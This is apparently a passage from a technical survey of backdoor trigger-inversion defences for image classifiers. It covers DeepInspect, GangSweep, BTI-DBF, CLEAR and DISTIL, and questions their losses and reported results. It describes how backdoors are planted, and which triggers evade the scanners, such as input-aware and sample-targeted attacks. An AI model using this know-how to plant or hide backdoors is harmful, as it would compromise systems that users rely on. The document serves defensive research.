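Chen and colleagues consider it acceptable, in at least one case, for the generator to collapse to one trigger. They describe the fixed trigger used in earlier attacks as a special case in which the trigger distribution is "constant-valued". If this is the distribution of triggers the attacker actually uses, then for a white square in a fixed corner it consists of a single point, and a generator that always outputs the square has learned it perfectly.

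The valid trigger distribution of Qiao and colleagues also includes the many working triggers that the attacker never uses. A generator that always produces the same trigger would miss nearly all of them.

The choice of meaning matters little for a scanner that only needs the size of the smallest working trigger, but it matters more for repair. Chen and colleagues generate a series of triggers for the target class and fine-tune the classifier on images that carry them. They write that the generator can construct "diverse trigger patterns for any target class". If the generator has collapsed, every trigger in the series is the same, and the procedure amounts to repair with a single recovered trigger.

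### Measuring the variety

The simplest test would be to fix a class, draw a thousand noise vectors and compare the resulting triggers. If the typical distance between two triggers is tiny compared with their size, the generator has collapsed. Ten separate runs of single-trigger optimization would give a useful reference, since Qiao and colleagues found that such runs produce quite different triggers on a backdoored classifier. A generator adds little if its triggers vary less than the ones from those ten runs.

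Pixel distance could still overstate how varied the triggers are, because they may differ only in places that don't affect the classifier. A more convincing test of whether the generator covers the distribution would be to count how many triggers it recovers from a classifier with several known triggers for the same class, such as Wang and colleagues' traffic sign network with nine white squares.

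Chen and colleagues do not report how much the generated triggers for a class vary, and neither does the chapter on DeepInspect in Chen's dissertation. The results cover trigger sizes, verdicts, running time and repair success, all of which could have come from a generator that produced only one trigger per class. The repair experiment might have provided evidence of variety, but it does not compare repair using many generated triggers with repair using one.

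Mopuri and colleagues measured the variety of the generated patterns indirectly, by counting how many labels account for 95% of the classifier's predictions once the patterns are in place. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, raising the weight of the diversity loss from 0.1 to 10 increased this count from 253 to 348 but reduced the share of images that changed label from 89.0% to 76.3%. However, a single fixed pattern can also spread images across many labels. In a separate test on another network, an older method that finds one pattern at a time reached a count of 173, compared with 257 for the generator. For a DeepInspect generator that works, the count would always be 1, since every image ends up in the target class.

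### One generator for thousands of classes

Sharing one generator across classes avoids a separate run for each class, which is useful even without variety within a class. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured on their face recognition network, Neural Cleanse would take about 10.6 hours to run on 2,622 classes. MESA would have to train at least one generator per class.

DeepInspect trains a single generator for all classes, but that generator still has to learn a trigger for each one. If the scanner draws a new target class for every image, one pass through 10,000 images gives each of MNIST's 10 classes about 1,000 examples, but a classifier with 2,622 classes would get only about four per class. Sharing a generator therefore saves time only if what it learns for one class helps with others. This seems plausible, because all the triggers pass through the same classifier and the generator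 can use the same layers to turn features into pixels for every class.

If the generator gets too little training on the attacker's target class, it may produce an unnecessarily large trigger that no longer stands out. The same problem does no harm for an ordinary class, because the scanner looks for small triggers. Chen and colleagues' results don't suggest that this happened on their two networks with 2,622 classes, where the scanner flagged the backdoor, but both networks had the same target class.

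In the reported timings, DeepInspect was somewhat slower than Neural Cleanse with 10 and 43 classes and several times faster with 1,000 and 2,622. The speedup may not come from sharing alone, because the runs on the large networks also used another time-saving technique.

### The autoencoder for large images

That device is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder learns to compress an image into a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and the decoder learns to restore the image from the embedding.

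When the classifier takes images of 224×224 pixels, DeepInspect places a trained decoder between the generator and the classifier. With three colour channels, such an image consists of 150,528 numbers, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. Chen and colleagues found that a generator with enough layers to produce outputs of this size took too much computation and was too unstable to train. They instead train an autoencoder on the images from model inversion. The generator then only has to produce an embedding, which the autoencoder's decoder expands to full size.

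The paper doesn't specify where the addition takes place. The scanner could decode G's output and add the result to the image, which would change the pixels in the same way on every image. It could also add G's output to the image's own embedding and decode the sum, which would make the pixel changes vary from image to image. It is also unclear whether L_pert measures the size of the embedding or of the decoded trigger. The two sizes may rank the classes differently, and the scanner's result depends on that ranking.

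A decoder also limits what the generator can produce. Because it was trained to restore images recovered by model inversion, it may be unable to draw a sharp white square or a watermark if nothing similar appeared among those images. The recovered trigger may then look quite different from the attacker's. The scanner can still work as long as the decoder can produce some small change that exploits the backdoor, and Chen and colleagues flagged all three of their large backdoored networks. Repair is more demanding because it needs triggers that resemble the original.

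Chen and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse can't use the autoencoder because it recovers a mask and a pattern separately. That is true of the mask-and-pattern formula, but single-trigger optimization could search directly for one embedding per class and pass it through the same decoder. A comparison with such a search would have shown how much of the benefit came from the autoencoder and how much from the shared generator.

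### Triggers that don't depend on the image

G receives noise z and a class but not the image, so each of its triggers is a fixed pattern that has to work on any image, apart from the possible effect of the autoencoder. At best, G learns a family of such patterns for each class, which vary with z but are not sample-specific.

Simple addition doesn't even fit every fixed trigger exactly. For a blended trigger with key image k and ratio α, the change to a photograph x is

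x′ − x = α · (k − x),

which depends on x. A fixed Δ can only approximate it, for example by using an average photograph in place of x. For a faint overlay the approximation may be good enough, because the part that varies between photographs is also faint.

The method is much less likely to work against the input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran, who trained their classifier to ignore a pattern made for a different image. The generator could still find a fixed change that forces images into the target class, but that change might be no smaller than the ones it finds for ordinary classes. Chen and colleagues tested only fixed squares and watermarks, from BadNets and TrojanNN, so their experiments don't show how the method performs on triggers that change with the image.

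They do suggest handling some other attacks by measuring the required change separately for each pair of source and target class. They propose this for clean-label attacks, in which the attacker poisons images without giving them wrong labels. It could also help with backdoors that work on only one source class. But a network with 2,622 classes has nearly 6.9 million such pairs. Adding the source class as another input to G would avoid training a separate generator for each pair, though the scanner would still have to compare the results for all of them.

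## Generators that take the image itself

An input-conditioned generator G takes an image x and outputs either a change that the scanner adds to the image, giving x + G(x), or the whole changed image. It can therefore produce a trigger that changes from image to image, which the generators in MESA and DeepInspect can't do because they don't take the image as input.

A generator that takes the image as input can in principle represent every kind of trigger described so far. For a fixed patch, it makes the same corner white on every image. For a blended overlay, it outputs α · (k − x), which DeepInspect's generator can only approximate. For WaNet, it outputs the difference between the warped image and the original.

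However, G(x) is deterministic, so it can produce different triggers for different images but only one for each image. The valid trigger distribution contains many triggers that would all work on the same image. Sampling several of them would require a generator that also takes noise, G(x, z), and none of the three methods in this section does.

### GangSweep

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *GangSweep*, trained a separate generator of this kind for each candidate class. They assume white-box access and a small set of labelled validation images. The generator is a ResNet, an architecture that had already worked well for translating images from one style to another. The scanner adds G(x) to the image and passes the result x′ = x + G(x) to the classifier f, whose weights stay fixed. For a candidate class t, the loss is

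L = L_pert + α · L_adv.

The first term, L_pert = E[‖G(x)‖₂], is the average L2 norm of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. The second is a margin loss,

L_adv = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ f(x′)ᵢ − f(x′)ₜ , k ),

where f(x′)ᵢ is the probability of class i and k is 0. Suppose t is 4, and the classifier gives a changed image a probability of 0.3 for class 4 and 0.6 for class 7. The margin loss is then 0.3. Once 4 becomes the most likely class, the loss is zero, and making the classifier more confident brings no further gain. The cross-entropy loss in Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect, by contrast, keeps rewarding higher confidence.

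The weight α starts at 2. In later iterations, it is 1/2 when L_pert is larger than L_adv and 2 when L_pert is smaller. Training therefore focuses on flipping images while the changes are small but ineffective, and on shrinking the changes once they work.

As written, the formula doesn't quite work, because its two terms are on different scales. A difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, whereas a 4×4 white square in a black corner of an MNIST digit has an L2 norm of 4. A generator that draws the square has a loss of 4, but one that changes nothing has a loss of at most 2. Averaging the squared changes over all 784 pixels before taking the root would cut the square's penalty to about 0.14, and drawing it would then lower the loss. Zhu and colleagues probably did something similar, though they don't mention it in the paper.

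GangSweep's penalty uses the L2 norm, which is much more lenient than the L1 norm towards faint triggers that cover the whole image. An overlay that changes every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.2 is roughly ten times the size of the white square by the L1 norm, but only 1.4 times by the L2 norm.

### Adversarial perturbations for every class

A generator that takes the image as input can also learn changes that have nothing to do with a backdoor. For almost any image and any class, some adversarial perturbation makes an ordinary classifier assign the image to that class. A flexible enough generator can learn to produce these perturbations and reach a high success rate for every class of a clean classifier, so a high success rate alone does not prove that a classifier has a backdoor.

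The size of the change becomes less informative too. For a given class, let s_fixed be the smallest average change that works if every image must receive the same pattern. Let s_G be the smallest if a generator chooses the change, and s_image the smallest if an optimizer treats each image separately. A flexible generator can always output a constant pattern, and a separate search for each image can always copy the generator, so

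s_image ≤ s_G ≤ s_fixed.

Neural Cleanse depends on s_fixed being much larger for ordinary classes than for the target class. Replacing s_fixed with s_G can make the changes for ordinary classes much smaller. The target class's small fixed patch has less room to shrink, so the gap narrows as the generator becomes more flexible.

Even on a backdoored classifier, it can be hard to tell whether a generator has found the trigger or only adversarial perturbations. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, observed that adversarial examples for a backdoored classifier behave similarly to images with the trigger. This similarity may help with repair, since a generator that finds only adversarial perturbations could still activate the backdoor. It doesn't help a scanner decide whether a classifier has a backdoor.

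### Perturbations that look alike

GangSweep compares the generator's outputs across images. Zhu and colleagues trained generators on an MNIST classifier that had been backdoored to label any image with a small triangle in the bottom right corner as an 8. Given an image of a 2 and an image of a 6, the generator for class 8 produced nearly the same perturbation, which resembled the triangle. The generator for class 0, which was not a backdoor target, produced very different perturbations for the two images.

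We would expect this from the loss. On the backdoored classifier, drawing the triangle is the lowest-loss way to get any digit classified as an 8. Without a backdoor, the best strokes for getting a 2 classified as a 0 differ from those for a 6.

GangSweep updates only the generator, so, as in DeepInspect, there is no game between two networks. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless credit the GAN, which they say learns the unknown distribution around the target class through such a game. To support their account, they compared the generator with three standard methods for computing adversarial perturbations, using two car images and a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 3×3 white square as the trigger. The standard methods gave random-looking perturbations that differed between the images, while the generator produced something like the square on both.

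That comparison was unfair. The standard methods treat each image separately, while a generator has to use the same weights for all images. The standard methods also had to keep the L2 norm of the change below 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of a square's 27 values by only 0.5 already gives a norm of about 2.6, so these methods could not draw the trigger within that limit.

Natural backdoors can also produce similar perturbations, so similarity doesn't prove tampering. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a person wears the same unusual glasses in all of their photographs in a clean face dataset, so the glasses may become a trigger for that person. Zhu and colleagues measure similarity by checking how often one image's perturbation also works on other images of the same class. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with four triggers, four classes passed their 90% threshold, but only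 one was the target class. Their scanner therefore also uses two scores based on how the perturbation shifts the classifier's outputs.

### Recovering several triggers together

An attacker can plant more than one trigger for the same class. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with white 4×4 squares in one, two or four corners. They also tested what they call a dynamic trigger, where each poisoned image carries either the left or the right square, chosen at random. This trigger isn't sample-specific, because both squares are fixed.

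In the examples with two squares, GangSweep's perturbation contained both squares, even when either one was enough to activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse found only one square or, for the dynamic trigger, a patch elsewhere. After repair with GangSweep's perturbations, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in all four set-ups.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. Their plots show a wide, flat region around Neural Cleanse's solutions. Once gradient descent enters this region, the gradient vanishes and the search stops, usually with a single trigger. GangSweep's loss has a clearer minimum, so they argue that its training is more likely to reach the best solution.

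But the best solution doesn't have to contain both squares. If the attacker always stamped the two squares together, the classifier may need both, and the smallest working trigger would include them. For the dynamic trigger, one square is enough, so drawing the second at full strength adds to the penalty without flipping any more images.

The L2 penalty may offer a better explanation. Suppose the effects of the squares add up, so that two squares at half brightness influence the classifier as much as one at full brightness:

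| Perturbation | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One square, full brightness | 16 | 4 |
| Two squares, half brightness | 16 | 2.83 |
| Four squares, quarter brightness | 16 | 2 |

Spreading the change over every trigger the classifier has learned gives the smallest L2 penalty, while the L1 penalty is the same however the change is divided. The effects won't add up this neatly in real classifiers, but Lin and colleagues found that a trigger mostly works at 70% of its training intensity, which suggests that weakened triggers still have some effect. If this explanation is right, Neural Cleanse with an L2 penalty might also recover several triggers without a generator, though Zhu and colleagues did not try this.

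### A generator for warped images

GangSweep's generator could produce a different trigger for every image, but its test looks for perturbations that stay the same. Zheng, Hua and Zhang (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks with Dynamic and Invisible Triggers*, dropped this requirement. They also train one generator per class, but theirs outputs the whole changed image. It is a U-Net, a network that first compresses an image and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail directly across. Their loss for class t is

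L = λ₁ · CE(t, f(G(x))) + λ₂ · MSE(x, G(x)) + λ₃ · LPIPS(x, G(x)).

CE is the cross-entropy loss, MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels, and LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the features of a separate trained network. In an ablation without LPIPS, the generator sometimes preserved the image's texture but changed its colours heavily. Zheng and colleagues explain that MSE may assign the same penalty to a change concentrated in one colour channel as to one spread across all three.

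Training starts with 20 passes in which a generator only learns to reproduce its input. The scanner then copies these weights to the generator for each class and trains each one with the full loss, so each generator starts by changing almost nothing and learns only the changes it needs to reach its class. The scanner flags a class if its generator makes unusually small changes on average, whether or not those changes look alike.

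Zheng and colleagues ran the scanner ten times on each of seven WaNet classifiers, which covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. It flagged the target class in 68 of the 70 runs, though in 13 of these it also flagged at least one ordinary class. The average anomaly score was between 1.89 and 1.95 on three of the seven clean classifiers used for comparison, and 1.99 on a fourth. These averages are just below the threshold of 2, so some individual runs on clean classifiers probably exceeded it.

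After repair with the generated images and 5% of CIFAR-10's training data, the attack succeeded 2.58% of the time, compared with 82.04% after fine-tuning on clean images alone. When the repair used 1% of the training data, the attack still succeeded 19.20% of the time.

These results are encouraging for warps, but WaNet is a fairly easy case of a changing trigger. The pixel changes differ between images but all come from the same warp, so the generator has to learn only one rule. Zheng and colleagues present the method as a defence against dynamic triggers in general but do not test it against the input-aware attack.

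### BTI-DBF

GangSweep and the method of Zheng and colleagues have to guess the target class and train a generator for each guess. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents BTI-DBF, which trains a single U-Net generator without specifying a target class. It first tries to find out which of the classifier's internal features matter for ordinary images, then trains the generator to change the others.

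Let h(x) be the features that the convolutional layers compute from an image, and let c be the remaining layers, so that f(x) = c(h(x)). A feature mask m assigns each feature a number between 0 and 1. In the first step, BTI-DBF looks for the mask that minimizes

ℓ(c(h(x) ⊙ m), y) − ℓ(c(h(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

over clean images x with correct labels y. Here ℓ is the classification loss, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask. The first term is low if the selected features are enough to classify the image correctly. The second rewards a mask whose leftover features lead to wrong predictions.

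In the second step, the mask stays fixed and the generator learns to minimize

‖(h(x) − h(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(h(x) − h(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖,

subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ. It has to leave the selected features alone and move the leftover ones as far as possible, while keeping the change to the image below the limit τ.

As a simplified example, suppose an MNIST classifier has four features. The first three respond to the shape of the digit, and the fourth responds to a white square in the corner. The first step would ideally give the mask (1, 1, 1, 0). In the second step, the generator could change the fourth feature by drawing the square, and the classifier would assign the image to the target class. The scanner can then identify the target class as the label that the generated images receive most often.

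Xu, Huang and colleagues tested BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 with six attacks. For each attack, they trained ten classifiers with different target classes and ran the method five times per classifier. It identified the correct target class in all 50 trials for each of five attacks and in 98% of trials for the sixth. Training took about 60 seconds.

They also ran the generator without the feature mask, so its only goal was to move all the features as far as possible. It found the target class in 68% of trials for BadNets patches, 24% for WaNet and 22% for the input-aware attack. Guessing would give 10%. For WaNet and the input-aware attack, whose triggers change from image to image, the unrestricted generator usually pushed images into a class other than the target, as we would expect if it was finding adversarial perturbations.

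Every classifier in this experiment had a backdoor, so the results don't show whether BTI-DBF can recognize a clean one. Xu, Huang and colleagues focus on repair, alternating the fine-tuning with further training of the generator. For BadNets, the attack's success rate was 21.54% after one round and 1.36% after repeated rounds. A deterministic generator produces only one trigger per image, so later rounds probably help by finding triggers that earlier ones missed.

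Working without a target class also helps against all-to-all backdoors, in which the target depends on the source class. For example, the trigger might turn a 3 into a 4 and a 4 into a 5. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that BTI-DBF's repair cut the average success rate of three such attacks from 89.05% to 2.49%.

### Missing a plain patch

*BAN* also reports a surprising weakness in BTI-DBF. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran the method on 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers per attack. It flagged 19 with input-aware triggers, but only 5 with BadNets patches, 7 with WaNet warps and none with blended overlays. The original paper's 100% for BadNets measures how often the method names the target class of a classifier known to have a backdoor, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

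This happens because nothing in the first step's objective limits the size of the feature mask, so the mask can select almost every feature. The selected features then classify images well, and too few features are left over to classify anything. For a BadNets classifier with 8,192 features, the entries of the mask summed to 8,054. The loss on the leftover features was 2.17, close to the 2.30 a classifier would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. These features carried almost no class information and did not point to the attacker's class.

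Xu, Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the mask, much as Neural Cleanse penalizes its pixel mask. With this fix, the method flagged 18 of 20 classifiers backdoored with BadNets, all 20 with blended overlays, and 18 with WaNet.

It isn't obvious why the penalty helps so much. For the BadNets classifier, the mask sum fell to 2,259, but the leftover features now classified clean images almost as well as the selected ones, with a loss of 0.26 against 0.21, so the new mask did not isolate the backdoor either. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor features produced by a simple patch are harder to separate because they are weaker than those produced by the more advanced attacks.

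The repaired method raised no false alarms on 20 clean ResNet-18 classifiers. But it flagged 6 of 20 clean VGG16 classifiers and 3 of 20 clean DenseNet121 classifiers, so adversarial perturbations remain a problem.

The two papers' results also differ for repair, where both use the same measure. For blended overlays on CIFAR-10, Xu, Huang and colleagues report that the attack's success rate was 7.92% after repair with the original method, while Xu, Liu and colleagues measured 100.00%. For BadNets, the figures are 1.36% and 13.12%. Xu, Liu and colleagues were testing BTI-DBF as a rival to their own defence, which perturbs the classifier's weights instead of training a generator, but they say they used BTI-DBF's default settings.

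### Input-aware triggers

Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack is a harder test because a pattern made for one image sends at most about 12% of other images to the target class.

This would defeat GangSweep's test if the generator learned to produce exactly the attacker's pattern for each image. The perturbations would fall far short of the 90% threshold, and the scanner would treat the target class as clean. GangSweep could flag the class only if its generator found some other perturbation that worked across images. Zhu and colleagues tested fixed patches, overlays and a trigger that can appear anywhere in the image, but no attack of this kind.

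BTI-DBF doesn't need the triggers to look alike, and its results are much better. It identified the target class in all 50 trials and flagged 19 of 20 classifiers in *BAN*. These results are the best evidence so far that an input-conditioned generator can handle sample-specific triggers. However, much of this success is due to the feature mask. Without it, the same generator found the target class in 22% of trials, hardly better than the 18% for Neural Cleanse, which uses a single fixed pattern.

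These numbers also don't prove that the generator reproduces the attacker's patterns. Xu, Huang and colleagues compared the features of generated images with those of images carrying the real trigger. The average distance was 0.03 for BTI-DBF and only 0.09 for Neural Cleanse, even though Neural Cleanse usually named the wrong class. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the trigger. The researchers leave the reason to future work.

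The method depends on the backdoor using different features from ordinary classification. Xu, Huang and colleagues tried to defeat it with a BadNets attack trained so that the backdoor features also classify clean images correctly. After repair, this attack succeeded only 0.78% of the time. They didn't try the same idea with input-aware triggers.

### Backdoors without a trigger

Some backdoor attacks have no trigger, in the usual sense, for a generator to recover. In a sample-targeted backdoor, the attacker aims to make the classifier mislabel one or a few particular images without adding anything to them. The simplest way is to put a photograph of a car into the training data with the label "cat". A subtler way is to slightly alter correctly labelled cat pictures so that their internal features resemble those of the car.

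Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *CLEAR*, tested GangSweep and Neural Cleanse on such attacks. Their set-up implies a total of 590 backdoored classifiers, and neither method detected any. Most of the researchers had also worked on GangSweep, so they had little reason to understate its performance. In their example, the perturbation GangSweep found looked like those it finds for clean classifiers.

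The generator's loss helps explain this failure, because it is an average over validation images, which the backdoor doesn't affect. Even if the chosen car photograph were among 10,000 validation images, the classifier would already assign it to the target class, so the best G(x) for it would be no change, and this one image would have almost no effect on the average. A defender who had the photograph could also find the mistake by classifying it.

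According to Zhu and colleagues, the attack bends the classifier's decision boundary around the chosen image into a small "pocket". *CLEAR* searches for these pockets without a generator. It looks for five nearby points in feature space that the classifier puts in one class while putting their average in another. It found 87% to 100% of the backdoored classifiers in tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs, and 60% to 95% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

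## Using a pretrained diffusion model to restrict the search

BTI-DBF tries to keep its generator away from adversarial perturbations by limiting which internal features it can change. A scanner can also limit the search to patterns that look like images. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model pretrained on millions of images, so it doesn't have to train a generator. For each pair of source and target classes, it runs the diffusion model separately, using the inspected classifier's gradients to steer it towards a candidate trigger. DISTIL then adds the resulting pattern to held-out images of the source class and scores how far the classifier's predictions shift towards the target class.

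### Classifier guidance

At each denoising step, a diffusion model computes a mean μ and covariance Σ from the current noisy image xₜ, then draws a slightly less noisy image from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance. Without further input, repeating these steps produces some plausible image.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to make the model produce a chosen class y. They multiply the probability of each possible next image x by p(y | x), the probability that the classifier assigns to y. For a single pixel, the log of the normal density is −(x − μ)²/(2Σ) plus a constant. Close to μ, the log of the classifier's probability is roughly a straight line, whose slope g is the gradient. Their sum,

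−(x − μ)²/(2Σ) + g · (x − μ),

is highest at x = μ + Σg. The next image therefore still comes from a normal distribution with the same spread, but the mean has moved by Σg. This is called classifier guidance.

Dhariwal and Nichol also multiply the gradient by a scale factor. With a factor of 1, the classifier gave their generated ImageNet pictures a probability of about 50% for the requested class, but the pictures didn't look like that class. Larger factors raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the pictures recognizable but less varied. At a factor of 10, 44% of real images fell within the range of the generated ones, compared with 63% without guidance.

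### One step of DISTIL

DISTIL uses the difference between two classes instead of the log probability of one, and adds random noise. The new mean is

μ̃ = μ + Σ · ∇[log f(target | xₜ) − log f(source | xₜ)] + λ₁ · ηₜ.

Here f is the inspected classifier, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels of xₜ. The noise ηₜ contains a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and λ₁ sets its strength. The scanner then draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean μ̃ and covariance Σ.

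A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each class. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so it doesn't depend on the logits of the other classes. As a result, its gradient doesn't shrink toward zero as the target class approaches a probability of 1, as the gradient of log f(target) alone would. However, the difference can be large even when the classifier predicts another class. If the classifier assigns 0.09 to the target, 0.001 to the source and 0.909 to a third class, it predicts the third class even though the target is 90 times as likely as the source.

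A confidence test catches such cases. After 50 steps, the scanner runs the classifier on the finished pattern and accepts the pattern only if the target class has a probability of at least about 0.95. Otherwise it starts again from new noise, up to five times. Mirzaei and colleagues don't specify what happens to a pair of classes that never passes.

The test uses the pattern by itself, as if it were an ordinary picture, so a convincing picture of the target class would pass on any accurate classifier, with or without a backdoor. The default version of the scanner doesn't use clean source images, but if the defender has some, the scanner can combine them with xₜ before computing the gradient, so that the search favours patterns that change the labels of real images.

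The descriptions of the noise are inconsistent. Mirzaei and colleagues write that they add it to the classifier's input, which would affect only the gradient, but the formula adds it to the mean, so it stays in the image. The pseudocode in the supplement to *DISTIL* also multiplies the noise by the step number. With λ₁ at 0.3, a value from one of the experiments, the noise would reach 15 in the first of 50 steps, while the diffusion model starts from noise with a standard deviation of 1. Noise that large would obscure the image, so the actual program probably scales it differently.

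Each run starts from new noise, so repeated runs for the same pair should give different patterns. If the guidance worked perfectly, it would draw a pattern x with a density proportional to

p(x) · f(target | x) / f(source | x),

where p(x) is the density of x under the diffusion model alone. This differs from the valid trigger distribution of Qiao and colleagues, which weights triggers only by how well they work. DISTIL also makes little use of the variety, because it keeps just one accepted pattern for each pair.

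### What "latent" means here

Mirzaei and colleagues write that DISTIL moves the search from pixels to the "latent space" of a diffusion model. In DISTIL's default diffusion model, *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), the latent variables are the noisy images x₁ to x_T. The latent space of many other image generators is a compressed code, like the embedding in DeepInspect's autoencoder, but GLIDE has no such code. It generates an image directly at 64×64 pixels, and a second diffusion model can then enlarge it to 256×256.

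Denoising restricts the search by pulling each step towards images that are likely under the diffusion model. The search doesn't have fewer dimensions, since a 64×64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture.

Which images are likely under a diffusion model depends on its training data. Mirzaei and colleagues call their version of GLIDE "lightweight", and it is probably the 300-million-parameter model that Nichol and colleagues released in place of their 3.5-billion-parameter one. Nichol and colleagues removed pictures of people from the smaller model's training data to limit misuse, so it might be a poor guide for scanning a face recognition network, which Mirzaei and colleagues did not try.

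### Gradients from noisy images

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their guiding classifier on images with the same noise as those in the diffusion process. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that a ready-made classifier generally can't be used for guidance, because the classifier has to be trained on noisy images. DISTIL uses a ready-made classifier anyway, because it has to inspect whichever one the defender received.

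Dhariwal and Nichol trained their diffusion model only to remove noise. They adapted the classifier for guidance and used its gradient during sampling. This conflicts with Mirzaei and colleagues' argument that pretrained guided diffusion models have already learned to follow gradients and can easily adapt to a new classifier.

Early in a run, xₜ is almost pure noise, and there is no reason to expect useful gradients from a classifier trained on ordinary pictures. Such a classifier can still guide the model to some extent. Nichol and colleagues mention earlier work that steered diffusion models with an ordinary CLIP model, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They got better results with a CLIP model trained on noisy images, and they suspect that the ordinary one does worse because noisy images are unlike its training data.

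This mismatch may even help a scanner if the backdoor tolerates noise better than the ordinary classes do. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) backdoored an ImageNet classifier with a 10×10 patch of random noise. Adding noise to the images sharply reduced accuracy on clean pictures, but the trigger remained highly effective. The gradient might then point towards the backdoor more reliably than towards any real object. This could help in the middle of a run, though probably not at the start, where the noise is much stronger.

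### The case for an image prior

An image prior is a preference for patterns that look like real images. Mirzaei and colleagues' argument for using one has four premises:

1. A search over pixels tends to end at adversarial perturbations, which exist for clean and backdoored classifiers alike.
2. Many of these perturbations don't look like images, so a diffusion model excludes them.
3. Many of the others are brittle, and added noise stops them from working.
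4. What remains is a shortcut that the classifier has learned, and a planted shortcut transfers from one image to another much better than a natural one.

Most of the method's parts were tested on classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme that released clean and backdoored networks in numbered rounds. The classifiers recognize synthetic traffic signs, and the triggers are coloured polygons or, in some rounds, photo filters.

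| Version | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search, with clean images | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| DISTIL, with clean images | 84.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| DISTIL, default | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| Default without added noise | 81.9 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Default with untuned settings | 80.6 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
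| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 81.9 | 80.3 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 78.4 |
| Diffusion model trained on LSUN | 78.6 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 77.0 |
| Fast variant | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 82.3 | 75.6 |

Mirzaei and colleagues report these numbers as accuracy, the percentage of classifiers that the scanner correctly calls clean or backdoored. The supplement to *DISTIL* gives the same numbers for the default version but labels them AUROC, the probability that a backdoored classifier gets a higher score than a clean one. It's unclear which label is right, but the versions can still be compared with each other.

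In the fairest comparison, between the two versions that use clean images, replacing the pixel search with the diffusion model raised the result from 74.5% to 84.5% in round 0 and from 57.4% to 83.9% in round 11. This is by far the largest effect in the table, and it supports the claim that an unrestricted search often goes wrong.

However, the change also replaced an optimizer with random sampling, and the paper doesn't describe the pixel search in enough detail to judge how good it was. Better pixel searches may exist. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger inversion by a team from Purdue reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 on four of the programme's image datasets from 2020 and 2021. Another team reached 0.61 to 0.71 on three of the same datasets, so the details of the search matter a lot.

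The diffusion model also makes adversarial perturbations less likely without ruling them out. Suppose a natural-looking pattern makes the target class 100 times as likely as the source, and an adversarial pattern has a density a million times lower under the diffusion model. To be the more probable result, the adversarial pattern must make the target class more than 100 million times as likely as the source, a difference of about 18 between the two logits. That is a large difference, but an unrestricted search can produce very confident predictions.

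Classifier guidance raises a concern because, as Ho and Salimans note, it follows the classifier's gradient and so can be interpreted as an adversarial attack on the classifier. In image generation, Nichol and colleagues compared guidance by CLIP with a method that needs no second network. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but human judges thought the other method's pictures matched the captions better. Nichol and colleagues suspect that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples, even though their CLIP model had been trained on noisy images.

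A diffusion model trained on ImageNet was 0.2 to 3.6 points worse than GLIDE, and one trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects such as bedrooms and cats, was 3.3 to 8.7 points worse. Both still did better than the pixel search in every round, even though only the pixel search had clean images. Photographs of bedrooms contain little information about traffic signs or coloured polygons, so the models probably help through something more general, such as a bias towards smooth areas and clear edges over pixel-level noise. If so, a simple penalty on rough patterns might give part of the benefit with much less computation, but Mirzaei and colleagues didn't test this.

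For clean classifiers, the supplement shows that DISTIL produces noisy patterns without clear structure. This is also surprising, because if the diffusion model kept the search close to realistic images, we would expect to see pictures, perhaps of the target class. Mirzaei and colleagues take the patterns as a sign that the method doesn't produce triggers where there are none. But the patterns also suggest that the guidance and the added noise can push the result well away from realistic images.

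Removing the added noise lowered the result in all six rounds, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. This consistency suggests the effect is probably real, but it is small compared with the effect of the diffusion model. In round 0, it is no larger than the standard deviation of 1.2 points between repeated runs.

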